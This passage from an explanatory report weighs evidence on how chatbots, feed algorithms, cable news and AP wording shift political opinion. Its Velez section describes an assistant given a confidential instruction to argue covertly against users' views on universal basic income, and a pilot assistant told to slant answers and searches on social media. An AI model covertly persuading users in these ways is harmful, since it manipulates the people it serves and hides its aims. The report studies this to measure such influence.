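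In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably affected the average change in beliefs. The trial's design may explain the apparent conflict with the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so it would have pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it. These effects would largely cancel out in an average that ignored which side the chatbot had taken.

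The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a short account of the research, concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is reasonable for false beliefs, the main subject of the research. The trials are less reassuring about framing, because they did not compare one ordinary way of answering with another. Chatbots have also changed since the trials, when they mostly relied on what they had learned in training. Many now search the web, and search engines show their own AI summaries.

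### From the experiment to ordinary use

All of these trials differ from ordinary use in ways that can inflate or shrink the measured effect, most importantly in how closely people attend to the conversation or text. Participants in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had to send at least two messages to be paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI. Most users rarely ask about any given issue, so a laboratory result greatly overstates the average effect on everyone who has access to an assistant. It may not overstate the effect on people who do ask, since someone deciding how to vote on a ballot measure may read more carefully than a participant with no interest in the assigned topic.

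Participants may also guess what a study is about. If people rate a statement, hear a chatbot argue for it and then rate it again, the purpose is fairly obvious, and some will report a change because they think the researchers want one. This inflates the measured effect. Repeating the question can also reduce it, because some people stick to their first answer to look consistent. Shu and colleagues partly avoided both problems by asking for opinions only after participants had read a historical summary, whose purpose is harder to guess than that of a chatbot that argues.

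Effects also fade. If the persistence that Hackenburg and colleagues found is typical, an effect measured straight after a conversation is about two and a half times as large as what remains a month later. At that rate, the 0.14 SD effect of the default strike summaries would fall to between 0.05 and 0.06 SD after a month, although a slant that people absorb while reading about history may fade faster or slower than an argument they remember having. If repeated exposure adds up, however, measuring a single session understates the effect of using an assistant with one default for years.

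The participants in most of these trials came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They are used to reading and following instructions, which probably inflates effects a little. Hackenburg and colleagues got nearly the same results when they weighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as willingness to discuss politics with an AI for pay. That difference matters less when estimating effects on people who already use assistants, since they have also chosen to talk to an AI.

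The trials also leave out competing sources, which usually inflates the measured effect. The inflation is probably greatest for famous politicians and least for subjects such as the Seattle strike, where an AI summary may be all a person reads on the topic.

Rival sources can also attack the assistant. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such attacks make ChatGPT less persuasive. The 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued against this view in three rounds of conversation. Among participants who received no warning about ChatGPT, agreement with the view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of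 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't lost interest. A milder warning, without the material about Altman, reduced persuasion by 23%, but a general notice that AI systems can be biased had no measurable effect. Warnings about bias also failed to protect people in the autocomplete study. Trials that leave out political attacks on AI companies may therefore overstate how persuasive assistants will be once those attacks are common. The overstatement may be smaller for default framing than for open persuasion, because a reader who sees only one accurate summary has little to argue against.

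Testing one topic at a time can overstate or understate an assistant's effect on beliefs. Researchers often choose topics on which people can still be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support for part of their research, and DiGiuseppe and Robison included only people who held a mistaken view. Effects on these topics will tend to be larger than on issues where most people have already made up their minds. But an assistant that leans the same way on strikes, taxes and policing might gradually change a person's general political outlook. A trial about strikes alone would not measure that change, so it would understate the total effect.

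Finally, participants answer before they can discuss the topic with other people. The trial understates the effect on the population if participants go on to persuade their friends, and overstates it if their friends talk them out of their new view. The trial also doesn't estimate the effect on people who never saw the AI's text.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: S6 and S10 are unused. Both are supplementary files of the Nature article whose page was refused as "not to be used", and I could not confirm that they are allowed, so Lin et al.'s effect sizes, control groups and follow-up results are missing. No page was supplied for the Science Advances autocomplete study; what is said about it comes from memory and needs checking. -->

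## Field experiments that last for weeks

In a single-session trial, everyone sees the AI's text. In a field experiment, researchers change one setting in a product and let people use it largely as they like for weeks, so the result also depends on how often people see the text. Velez and colleagues ran such an experiment with an AI assistant in the summer of 2026. The closest comparisons are social media experiments in which researchers changed the algorithm that picks and orders the posts in people's feeds. Companies choose both feed algorithms and assistants' default framings, and most users don't change them.

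### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant so they could change its instructions for only some users. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and could search the web and hold spoken conversations. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the assistant and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.

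The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a confidential instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 had the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also had the unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

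The covert instruction allowed the assistant to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday conversations about jobs and money give the assistant chances to raise it.

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The covert group had moved 0.034 SD towards the assistant's side, compared with everyone who had used the unmodified assistant. The standard error was 0.018, which gives a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.069. The result was narrowly significant on the researchers' preregistered test, which looked only for movement towards the assistant's side. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

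To express these effects as votes, the team treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. The covert assistant shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The plausible range for the 1-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close election.

The comparison also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, while many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. The researchers dropped a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the effects in the British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 0.13 and 0.15 SD would have remained after a month.

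### How often the argument reached anyone

The researchers expected the assistant to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so for only a third. The team then gave all three groups a daily news story about the economy and suggested conversation topics, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. People having access to content but not seeing it is a familiar problem in this kind of research, and it also arose in an experiment that gave students in Beijing access to the uncensored internet.

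Most other political subjects came up even less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The 3,160 participants held about 202,500 conversations during the eight weeks, so only about 80 were about abortion. Even an assistant with a strong slant on abortion would have had few chances to influence them.

Some mentions of UBI didn't argue for the assigned side. To estimate the message's effect on the people it reached, the researchers counted people as reached only if the assistant argued that side in at least one of their conversations. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share reached by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this increase, as in the railway example, gives a complier effect of 0.068 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51, calculated from unrounded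 figures). This would be an overestimate if hedged mentions of UBI also changed some people's minds.

### Why rare exposure does not explain the whole gap

The complier effect was about a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation. The two should have been close if the covert assistant had failed only because it seldom reached people. Incomplete exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

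Part of the explanation is probably that the covert message was short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words and were part of an answer about something else, compared with 212 words in an open conversation. The models could persuade people, since in a separate trial of single open conversations, DeepSeek moved people's views on UBI by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD.

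Fading probably contributed too. About a quarter of respondents to the final survey had had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the effect fell to 0.087 SD. This evidence is only suggestive, because they had not planned the analysis and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from the rest.

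Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure had more effect. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings the assistant would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that the amount of exposure doesn't matter. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish that from zero.

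The weekly surveys have the same weakness. They included one question about UBI in each of seven weeks, and the estimated effects stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD with no upward trend. These estimates can't show whether the effect of covert persuasion grows slowly or not at all, because for the first five weeks the assistant had mentioned UBI to no more than a third of the group. An effect proportional to exposure would have been at most about 0.02 SD in those weeks, roughly the size of the standard error in any one week.

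### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant felt biased (0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD for each). All these effects were at least three times as large as the change in opinion. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers.

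That seems right for an assistant that brings up its own subject. The covert group did not use the assistant less, but participants earned money for ten conversations a week, so this is a poor test of whether they would have left. A slanted default may be harder to notice, because somebody who asks about UBI expects to read facts about it, while a sentence about UBI in an answer about a household budget is slightly odd.

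### Limits in both directions

Velez and colleagues list several reasons why a real company might have a smaller effect than they did. They picked an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to talk to the assistant and added features that steered them towards the economy.

Other features of the design mean that the experiment may understate how much a determined company could change beliefs. Such a company could give its assistant a less cautious instruction, train the model to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. Its users could also have known the product for years, while these participants had used theirs for about a month before the experiment and knew that they might encounter persuasive information.

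The sample is another source of uncertainty. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and voted more often than registered voters in general. People who join such a study may respond to an assistant differently from people who ignore the email. Nobody knows whether these limits together make 0.034 SD too high or too low an estimate of a real covert campaign's effect.

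### A default that leans in every relevant answer

A bigger difficulty than any of these is that the experiment did not test default framing. The assistant had to find a reason to mention UBI and then make its argument in a sentence or two. A default lean affects the whole answer whenever a user raises the subject, and it can affect answers on many subjects at once.

The assistant also differed from a default framing because it argued against whatever each person already thought. Opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it and supporters moved 0.022 SD away. Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, so these movements nearly cancelled out, and average support across the two groups rose by less than 0.01 SD. The assistant mainly brought people's views slightly closer together. A default that leans towards UBI would push both groups the same way, so it could move the average.

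A slight lean doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than a covert argument. More people see the lean, but it may be too slight to persuade anyone. The experiment could also easily have missed an effect smaller than the one it found. With a standard error of 0.018, it would miss a true effect of 0.034 SD about four times in ten. The control group's assistant also had its own default framing, including any lean on UBI that DeepSeek and Claude already had. Both groups saw that lean, so comparing them can't measure its effect.

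Velez and colleagues came closer to testing a default in a pilot during the month before the main experiment. They randomly assigned each of the 4,423 enrolled participants one of two versions of the assistant, which differed only in how they answered when a user brought up social media. One argued that social media benefits mental health and did not bring up harms unprompted. The other gave roughly equal weight to benefits and harms. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with their assigned version.

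People with the one-sided version ended up 0.17 SD more favourable to social media, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about UBI. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and about nine weeks after the team removed the instructions it was 0.03 SD, too small to detect. The effect on one belief lasted longer. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They may have kept an impression of what experts think after most of the change in their own opinions faded, though this was one item of five, and the researchers had not preregistered the pilot.

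The pilot directly compares two ways of answering the same question, but its design makes a large effect more likely than ordinary use would. The assistant had instructions to persuade and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence, which is a much heavier slant than the strike summaries had. Participants also had a financial reason to raise the subject. The 0.17 SD is best read as the effect of a strongly slanted answer on people who ask, and it does not account for how rarely people ask.

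### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Social media experiments can test the full effect of a default, because everyone who opens the app sees the feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a choice that X, formerly Twitter, offered users in 2023. Users could read a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, or an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. The algorithmic feed was the default, and 76% of participants were using it when the study began.

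The researchers randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X did not help with the study, which 4,965 people completed. Because participants started on different feeds, the study contains two experiments. One compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compares people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

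Switching on the algorithm moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Those who switched it on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

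Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.017 SD, indistinguishable from zero. This part of the study had about three times as many participants as the other, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), party identity may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts. A study of defaults that measured only party loyalty would have missed the effect on opinions.

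The researchers collected the first hundred posts that some participants saw in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. In the algorithmic feed, the share of posts from political activists was higher (27.3%, up from 21.5%), as was the share of conservative posts (17.1%, up from 14.6%), while the liberal share was only slightly higher (33.0%, up from 32.0%). Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, even though it moved people to the right. An auditor who looked at that feed alone might have predicted the opposite effect, because the shift towards conservative posts was visible only in comparison with the chronological feed.

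Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed which accounts people followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who left it off. The chronological feed also shows posts from accounts people follow, so those who had used the algorithm for years and then switched it off would keep seeing posts from many of the accounts it had led them to follow.

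Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who reject an algorithm also react to it more strongly. Participants had chosen their original feed themselves, and those on the chronological feed, who had rejected the default, were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and still found the asymmetry, but they accept that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. The experiment can't settle this because it never switched the algorithm off again for the people who had just switched it on. Doing so and surveying them some weeks later would show directly whether their opinions moved back.

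The study has other weaknesses. It relied on most participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly had. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to confirm this. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

### The 2020 Meta experiments

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence on feed algorithms came from several experiments that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked on with outside academics around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed for some users with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy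 sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

Another experiment kept the algorithm but changed what it favoured. In a study with 23,377 participants, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. A typical participant saw 92 such posts a day, down from 143. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

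Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects", a phrase that Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quoted. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as modest. In an essay on the experiments, Cunningham (2023) points out that they could detect effects of about 0.03 SD on hostility between the parties' supporters. Over the previous forty years, that hostility had grown by about 1.1 SD in the United States, or just under 0.03 SD a year. Even if Facebook's algorithm had caused all of that growth, a few months without it might not have produced a detectable change. Cunningham does not believe the algorithm caused all of it. Polarisation was rising long before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to be online.

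The Meta and X studies mostly measured different things, so their results differ less than they seem to. The Meta researchers concentrated on polarisation, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation on X either. Nyhan and colleagues asked about policy issues, but they scored how closely people's positions matched each person's ideology. If a feed pushed everyone to the right, conservatives would score higher on this scale and liberals lower, and the average might not change.

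Facebook's default also changed during the experiment, because Meta took emergency measures after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

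### What removing a default can reveal

All three results, from X, Facebook and Instagram, come from removing an algorithm that people had already used, often for years. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Andy Guess, a lead researcher on the Meta project, said that some participants had used these platforms for more than a decade before the three-month experiment. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020 election* (2023), the project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the change may have been too short, that the platforms may have been around for too long, or that people may have had other sources.

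The same problem would arise with an assistant. Suppose the country with the railway debate has had the worker default for three years. A researcher gives half of the users a balanced default for two months and finds that both halves are equally opposed to a ban on strikes. The worker default may never have had any effect, or it may have persuaded people in the first year, and both halves have kept their opinions since. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only what two more months of the old default add.

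In another experiment from the Meta project, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Attitudes again stayed the same, but participants' knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 SD. Guess explains in the interview that most political news on Facebook arrived through reshares, and that the questions concerned events of the past week. Knowing about such recent events requires a continuing supply of news, whereas an opinion about immigration can last without one. The result suggests that removing a source can reveal its effect on knowledge that has to be kept up to date.

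Having people quit a platform altogether might reveal more. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment that did this with Facebook did reduce political polarisation, which would fit their explanation, since participants also lost the accounts they followed. Cunningham is unconvinced, because the experiment's measure of polarisation included a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and staying off Facebook changes what news people see. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant.

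There is also some evidence against the idea that long use of Facebook had already changed people's views before the experiment. If it had, people who had joined recently should have responded differently from those who had joined long before, but Nyhan and colleagues found no such difference. They still say that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use, and that increasing exposure to like-minded sources may not have the opposite effect of reducing it. They chose to reduce exposure for ethical reasons, because increasing it might have made people more extreme.

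It is unclear how far the asymmetry applies to assistants. On X, the accounts that people had followed could keep supplying similar posts. In the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, participants had no continuing source of the one-sided answers after the researchers withdrew them, and the effect mostly disappeared within nine weeks. An assistant's memory of earlier conversations, or a user's habit of reading websites it recommended, might prolong exposure as the followed accounts could, but neither experiment tested this. A few weeks of exposure to a default may also have a less lasting effect than several years.

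The safer approach is to introduce a framing to people who have not yet seen it, such as new users or existing users asking about an issue that has just arisen. Researchers could then withdraw the framing from half of them and keep measuring both groups, which would show the framing's effect and how much of it remains after withdrawal. A trial that only removes an established default can show that the default still has an effect, but a null result is not good evidence that it never had one.

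### People outside the sample

Neither the UBI experiment nor the X experiment measured spillovers. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, surveyed only the people whose feeds they had assigned, not the people who read those participants' posts.

When researchers change a setting for only a few people, the people around them also keep the old one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that participants on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. The algorithm therefore still affected participants indirectly, by influencing what their friends read and shared. Cunningham guesses that, after accounting for such differences and the experiments' short duration, the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. That multiplier is a rough personal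 estimate, but the reason for expecting some difference is sound.

The people who produce content may also respond. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) points out that the work of Guess and colleagues does not cover the possibility that ranking algorithms change what users write. If angry posts spread further, people have a reason to write more of them, and everyone's feed becomes angrier, including the chronological ones. Comparing two groups of readers can't detect this because both groups read the same writers. Assistants could have a similar effect. Velez and colleagues mention a growing concern about attempts to influence the sources that chatbots draw on, and a campaign that learned which facts an assistant tends to repeat could rewrite its own web pages accordingly. People who have never used the assistant would also read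 those pages.

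## Natural experiments with television and newspapers

Field experiments usually change a setting for a few thousand people while everyone around them keeps the old one. Economists have studied how television channels and newspaper wording spread to find out what happens when a change reaches a whole community. Most of their studies are natural experiments, which depend on accidents such as the date a cable company signed a contract.

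### Fox News and the cable companies

Fox News, a conservative American news channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. Its managers had to reach a deal with each cable company. The companies often had to drop another channel to make room, and they signed at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband carried Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which had signed late, carried it in only 7.5%. As a result, one town could have the channel while a neighbouring town with similar voters did not.

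*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News by 2000 than in towns without it. Across all the towns, it rose by 3.5 points, so the channel accounted for only a small part of the change. About 35% of households could watch Fox News in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated its national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. They think this probably decided the extremely close election.

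This difference-in-differences calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the vote would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns without Fox News. The towns don't have to be alike in other respects. For example, those with Fox News were more than twice as large as the others, but this biases the estimate only if large towns were already moving towards the Republicans faster than small ones.

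Researchers can't directly test the assumption that towns with and without the channel would have changed in the same way if it had never arrived. They can look for signs that the assumption is false, usually by making the same comparison in earlier years. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the towns that later got Fox News had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than the others from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996. But an earlier draft of their paper found no effect of Fox News, so the effect they later reported may depend on the choice of data and method.

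The channel seems to have changed more than opinions of one candidate. It raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it gave most Senate candidates no direct coverage. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if competing sources dilute a slant. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, which suggests that viewers had not gradually learned to discount the slant, though a growing audience could have hidden such learning.

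Votes are an imperfect measure of belief, because a channel can change an election result by getting people to the polls without changing anyone's mind. Turnout rose in towns with Fox News, especially in Democratic-leaning districts, and part of the Republican gain probably came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed home. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by the same economists, therefore separates voters who switched sides from non-voters who turned out.

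### The persuasion rate

A half-point change in a town's vote could mean that many people saw a weak message or that a few people saw a strong one. To separate these cases, economists calculate a persuasion rate, the share of exposed people, among those not already convinced, whom a message moved:

persuasion rate = difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure ÷ share not already convinced

Suppose the Republican vote is 0.5 points higher in towns with a channel than in similar towns without it, and the share of residents who watch the channel is 10 points higher. If only those extra viewers changed their votes, 5% of them did (0.5 ÷ 10). But half the public already voted Republican and could not be won over, so all the converts came from the other half. The persuasion rate is therefore 10% (0.005 ÷ 0.10 ÷ 0.5).

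Dividing by exposure is the same step that turns an intention-to-treat effect into a complier effect. The second division makes it easier to compare messages whose audiences differ in how many people are left to persuade. The result is a net figure, because each person the message pushes the other way cancels out one it persuades.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated, with a small adjustment for turnout, that Fox News convinced between 3% and 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. They counted anyone who remembered watching the channel in the past week as a viewer. When they counted only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour, the difference in exposure was much smaller, so the same votes gave a persuasion rate of between 11% and 28%. A persuasion rate for an assistant would be just as sensitive to whether "exposed" meant having the app, asking about politics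 or reading the slanted answer.

For comparison, they calculated rates of about 8% for a 30-second political advertisement shown in a laboratory and 11% for a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, which they class as left-wing. The newspaper experiment, by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, also gave some households the right-wing *Washington Times*. The Democratic vote rose in that group too, though the increase was not statistically significant. The 11% measures the effect of getting the *Post* rather than no free newspaper, and much of that effect may be unrelated to the paper's slant.

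### Channel numbers as an instrument

By 2008, nearly every cable subscriber could watch Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox News's channel number instead. The oldest and most popular channels mostly have low numbers. A viewer flicking upwards from one of them after a programme ends is more likely to stop at channel 25 than at channel 65, so people watch Fox News more where it has a lower number.

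The channel number serves here as an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes people's exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. People who watch a lot of Fox News vote Republican more often, but many would do so anyway. An instrument isolates the part of their viewing that is unrelated to their politics. It must affect viewing, be unrelated to other causes of the vote, and affect the vote only through viewing.

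The history of cable television suggests that channel numbers meet these conditions. In the mid-1990s, cable companies were upgrading their equipment and adding many channels, often giving each one the next free number. They seldom changed the numbers later, to avoid confusing customers. The number Fox News got in a given town therefore depended a good deal on when the local company happened to upgrade and sign its contracts.

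Martin and Yurukoglu first measured how Fox News's channel number affected viewing between 2005 and 2008. Where the number was one standard deviation lower, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week. They then compared the viewing predicted from channel numbers with the 2008 presidential vote in each ZIP code, and estimated that the additional 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican share by 0.3 percentage points.

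The 2.5 minutes is an average across all households, including those that never watched the channel, and probably reflects a lot of extra viewing by a few people. The 0.3 points applies only to people whose viewing depends on the channel number. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that these people have weaker political attachments than most and are easier to persuade. If so, the same extra viewing would move a committed partisan less.

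A cable company might have given Fox News a low channel number because its customers were conservative, which would make the estimate too high. Satellite subscribers provided a check, since they live in the same areas but see a national list of channels. If local taste had determined the cable numbers, Fox News should also have been more popular with satellite subscribers where its cable number was low. But the cable number predicted only how much cable subscribers watched Fox News, not how much satellite subscribers did. Areas that had voted or donated more heavily for Republicans in 1996 didn't have lower numbers either.

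The estimate is still imprecise. The plausible range for the effect of 2.5 minutes was about 0.01 to 0.6 points when the researchers compared areas within the same state, and it included zero when they compared areas within the same county. The equivalent estimate for MSNBC, which had recently become more liberal, was too imprecise to show whether the channel had any effect.

Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox News on cable in 2000 actually had it. With better data, the estimated effect on the 2000 vote was between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The original conclusion still held, but the error shows how easily researchers can misjudge exposure, even when they only need to know whether a town had a channel.

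Martin and Yurukoglu also report much larger figures. They estimate that removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. These estimates come from a mathematical model rather than a comparison of places. In the model, viewers' politics move towards those of the channels they watch, by an amount that depends on how many hours they watch. Viewers also prefer channels that share their politics, so a small initial lean can grow from year to year.

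The researchers set the strength of this process so that simulated data matched their measurements, but the model also relies on assumptions that those measurements can't test. For example, it assumes that viewers are never repelled by a channel and pushed the other way. It also extrapolates from a few extra minutes of viewing to the disappearance of an entire channel. The 6.34 points is what would follow if the model were right, and is much weaker evidence than the 0.3 points.

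### One supplier, many newspapers

The cable channel Fox News is a poor match for default framing because it chose its own topics and guests as well as its wording. DellaVigna and Kaplan say they can't tell whether its slant or its choice of topics moved voters. The Associated Press (AP) is a closer parallel. This news agency supplies articles to newspapers and broadcasters across the political spectrum, and many of them publish the articles with little or no change. In April 2013, the AP abruptly stopped using the term "illegal immigrant", which its guidelines had recommended.

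Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, studied how this affected local news and opinion. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), the term almost vanished from AP articles, mostly because they no longer mentioned immigrants' legal status directly. The amount of immigration coverage did not change, and neither did its slant in other respects, which Djourelova measured by comparing its phrases with those of Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

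The amount of coverage can change attitudes by itself. Marginal Revolution's *Covering immigration is a mixed bag* (2025) quotes a French study that followed the same people from 2013 to 2017 and linked their attitudes to the news on their preferred television channel. More coverage of immigration made moderates more likely to become either very positive or very negative, mainly because it brought existing prejudices to mind. Since the AP's coverage stayed at the same level, this effect is unlikely to explain what happened in the United States.

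**Measuring reliance on the AP.** Every newspaper had access to the same announcement, so Djourelova needed to know which ones depended on AP copy before the change. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, many newspapers print AP text without crediting it. Even among articles whose openings were virtually identical to the AP's, no more than 60% gave credit. To find uncredited copies, Djourelova compared the opening of each article that used the word "immigrant" with AP articles from the day before, and counted it as copied if more than half of the text was identical. Djourelova added these to the credited articles to measure each outlet's reliance, then averaged that measure across the newspapers read in each county, giving more weight to those with more readers.

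**Changes in local wording.** Across the 2,385 outlets in the main analysis, the share of articles about immigrants that used "illegal immigrant" was already falling for several reasons. The Pew Research Center (2013) noted that other news organisations, including the *Los Angeles Times*, announced bans that year. A drop in the national figure would therefore be weak evidence of the AP's influence. But outlets that relied more on the AP reduced their use of the term by 7.2 percentage points more than the others. An earlier version of the study, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, put the relative decline at 28%.

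At daily newspapers, nearly all of this extra decline came from copied articles. Journalists at AP-reliant papers did not detectably change the wording of their own articles. So the new wording spread mostly because editors printed what the AP sent them, not because local journalists came to agree with it.

**Changes in opinion.** Djourelova compared answers to a large national election survey before and after the change, in counties whose newspapers relied heavily on the AP and in other counties. The main analysis covered about 192,000 people in 2,143 counties. Support for increasing border security, typically about 55%, fell by 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of additional reliance on the AP. The American Economic Association puts this drop at roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

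On an index of all the survey's immigration questions, the effect was about 0.01 SD, too small for the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant to have detected. But this estimate is an average over everyone in a county, including people who never read a newspaper.

People in AP-reliant counties also became less supportive of letting police question suspected illegal immigrants and of fining businesses that employ them. The estimates for granting legal status were in the same direction but smaller, and not statistically significant in any single year. Moderates and people living in places with few immigrants changed most, perhaps because they started with weaker views and had less personal experience to weigh against what they read.

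The effect on opinion took time to appear. In the 2013 survey, the first after the ban, support for border security differed by about 0.3 points per standard deviation of reliance, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2014, 2016 and 2017 the difference was between 0.8 and 1.4 points. These yearly figures are too imprecise to show whether the effect kept growing, but it had not faded after four years, probably because readers kept seeing the new wording.

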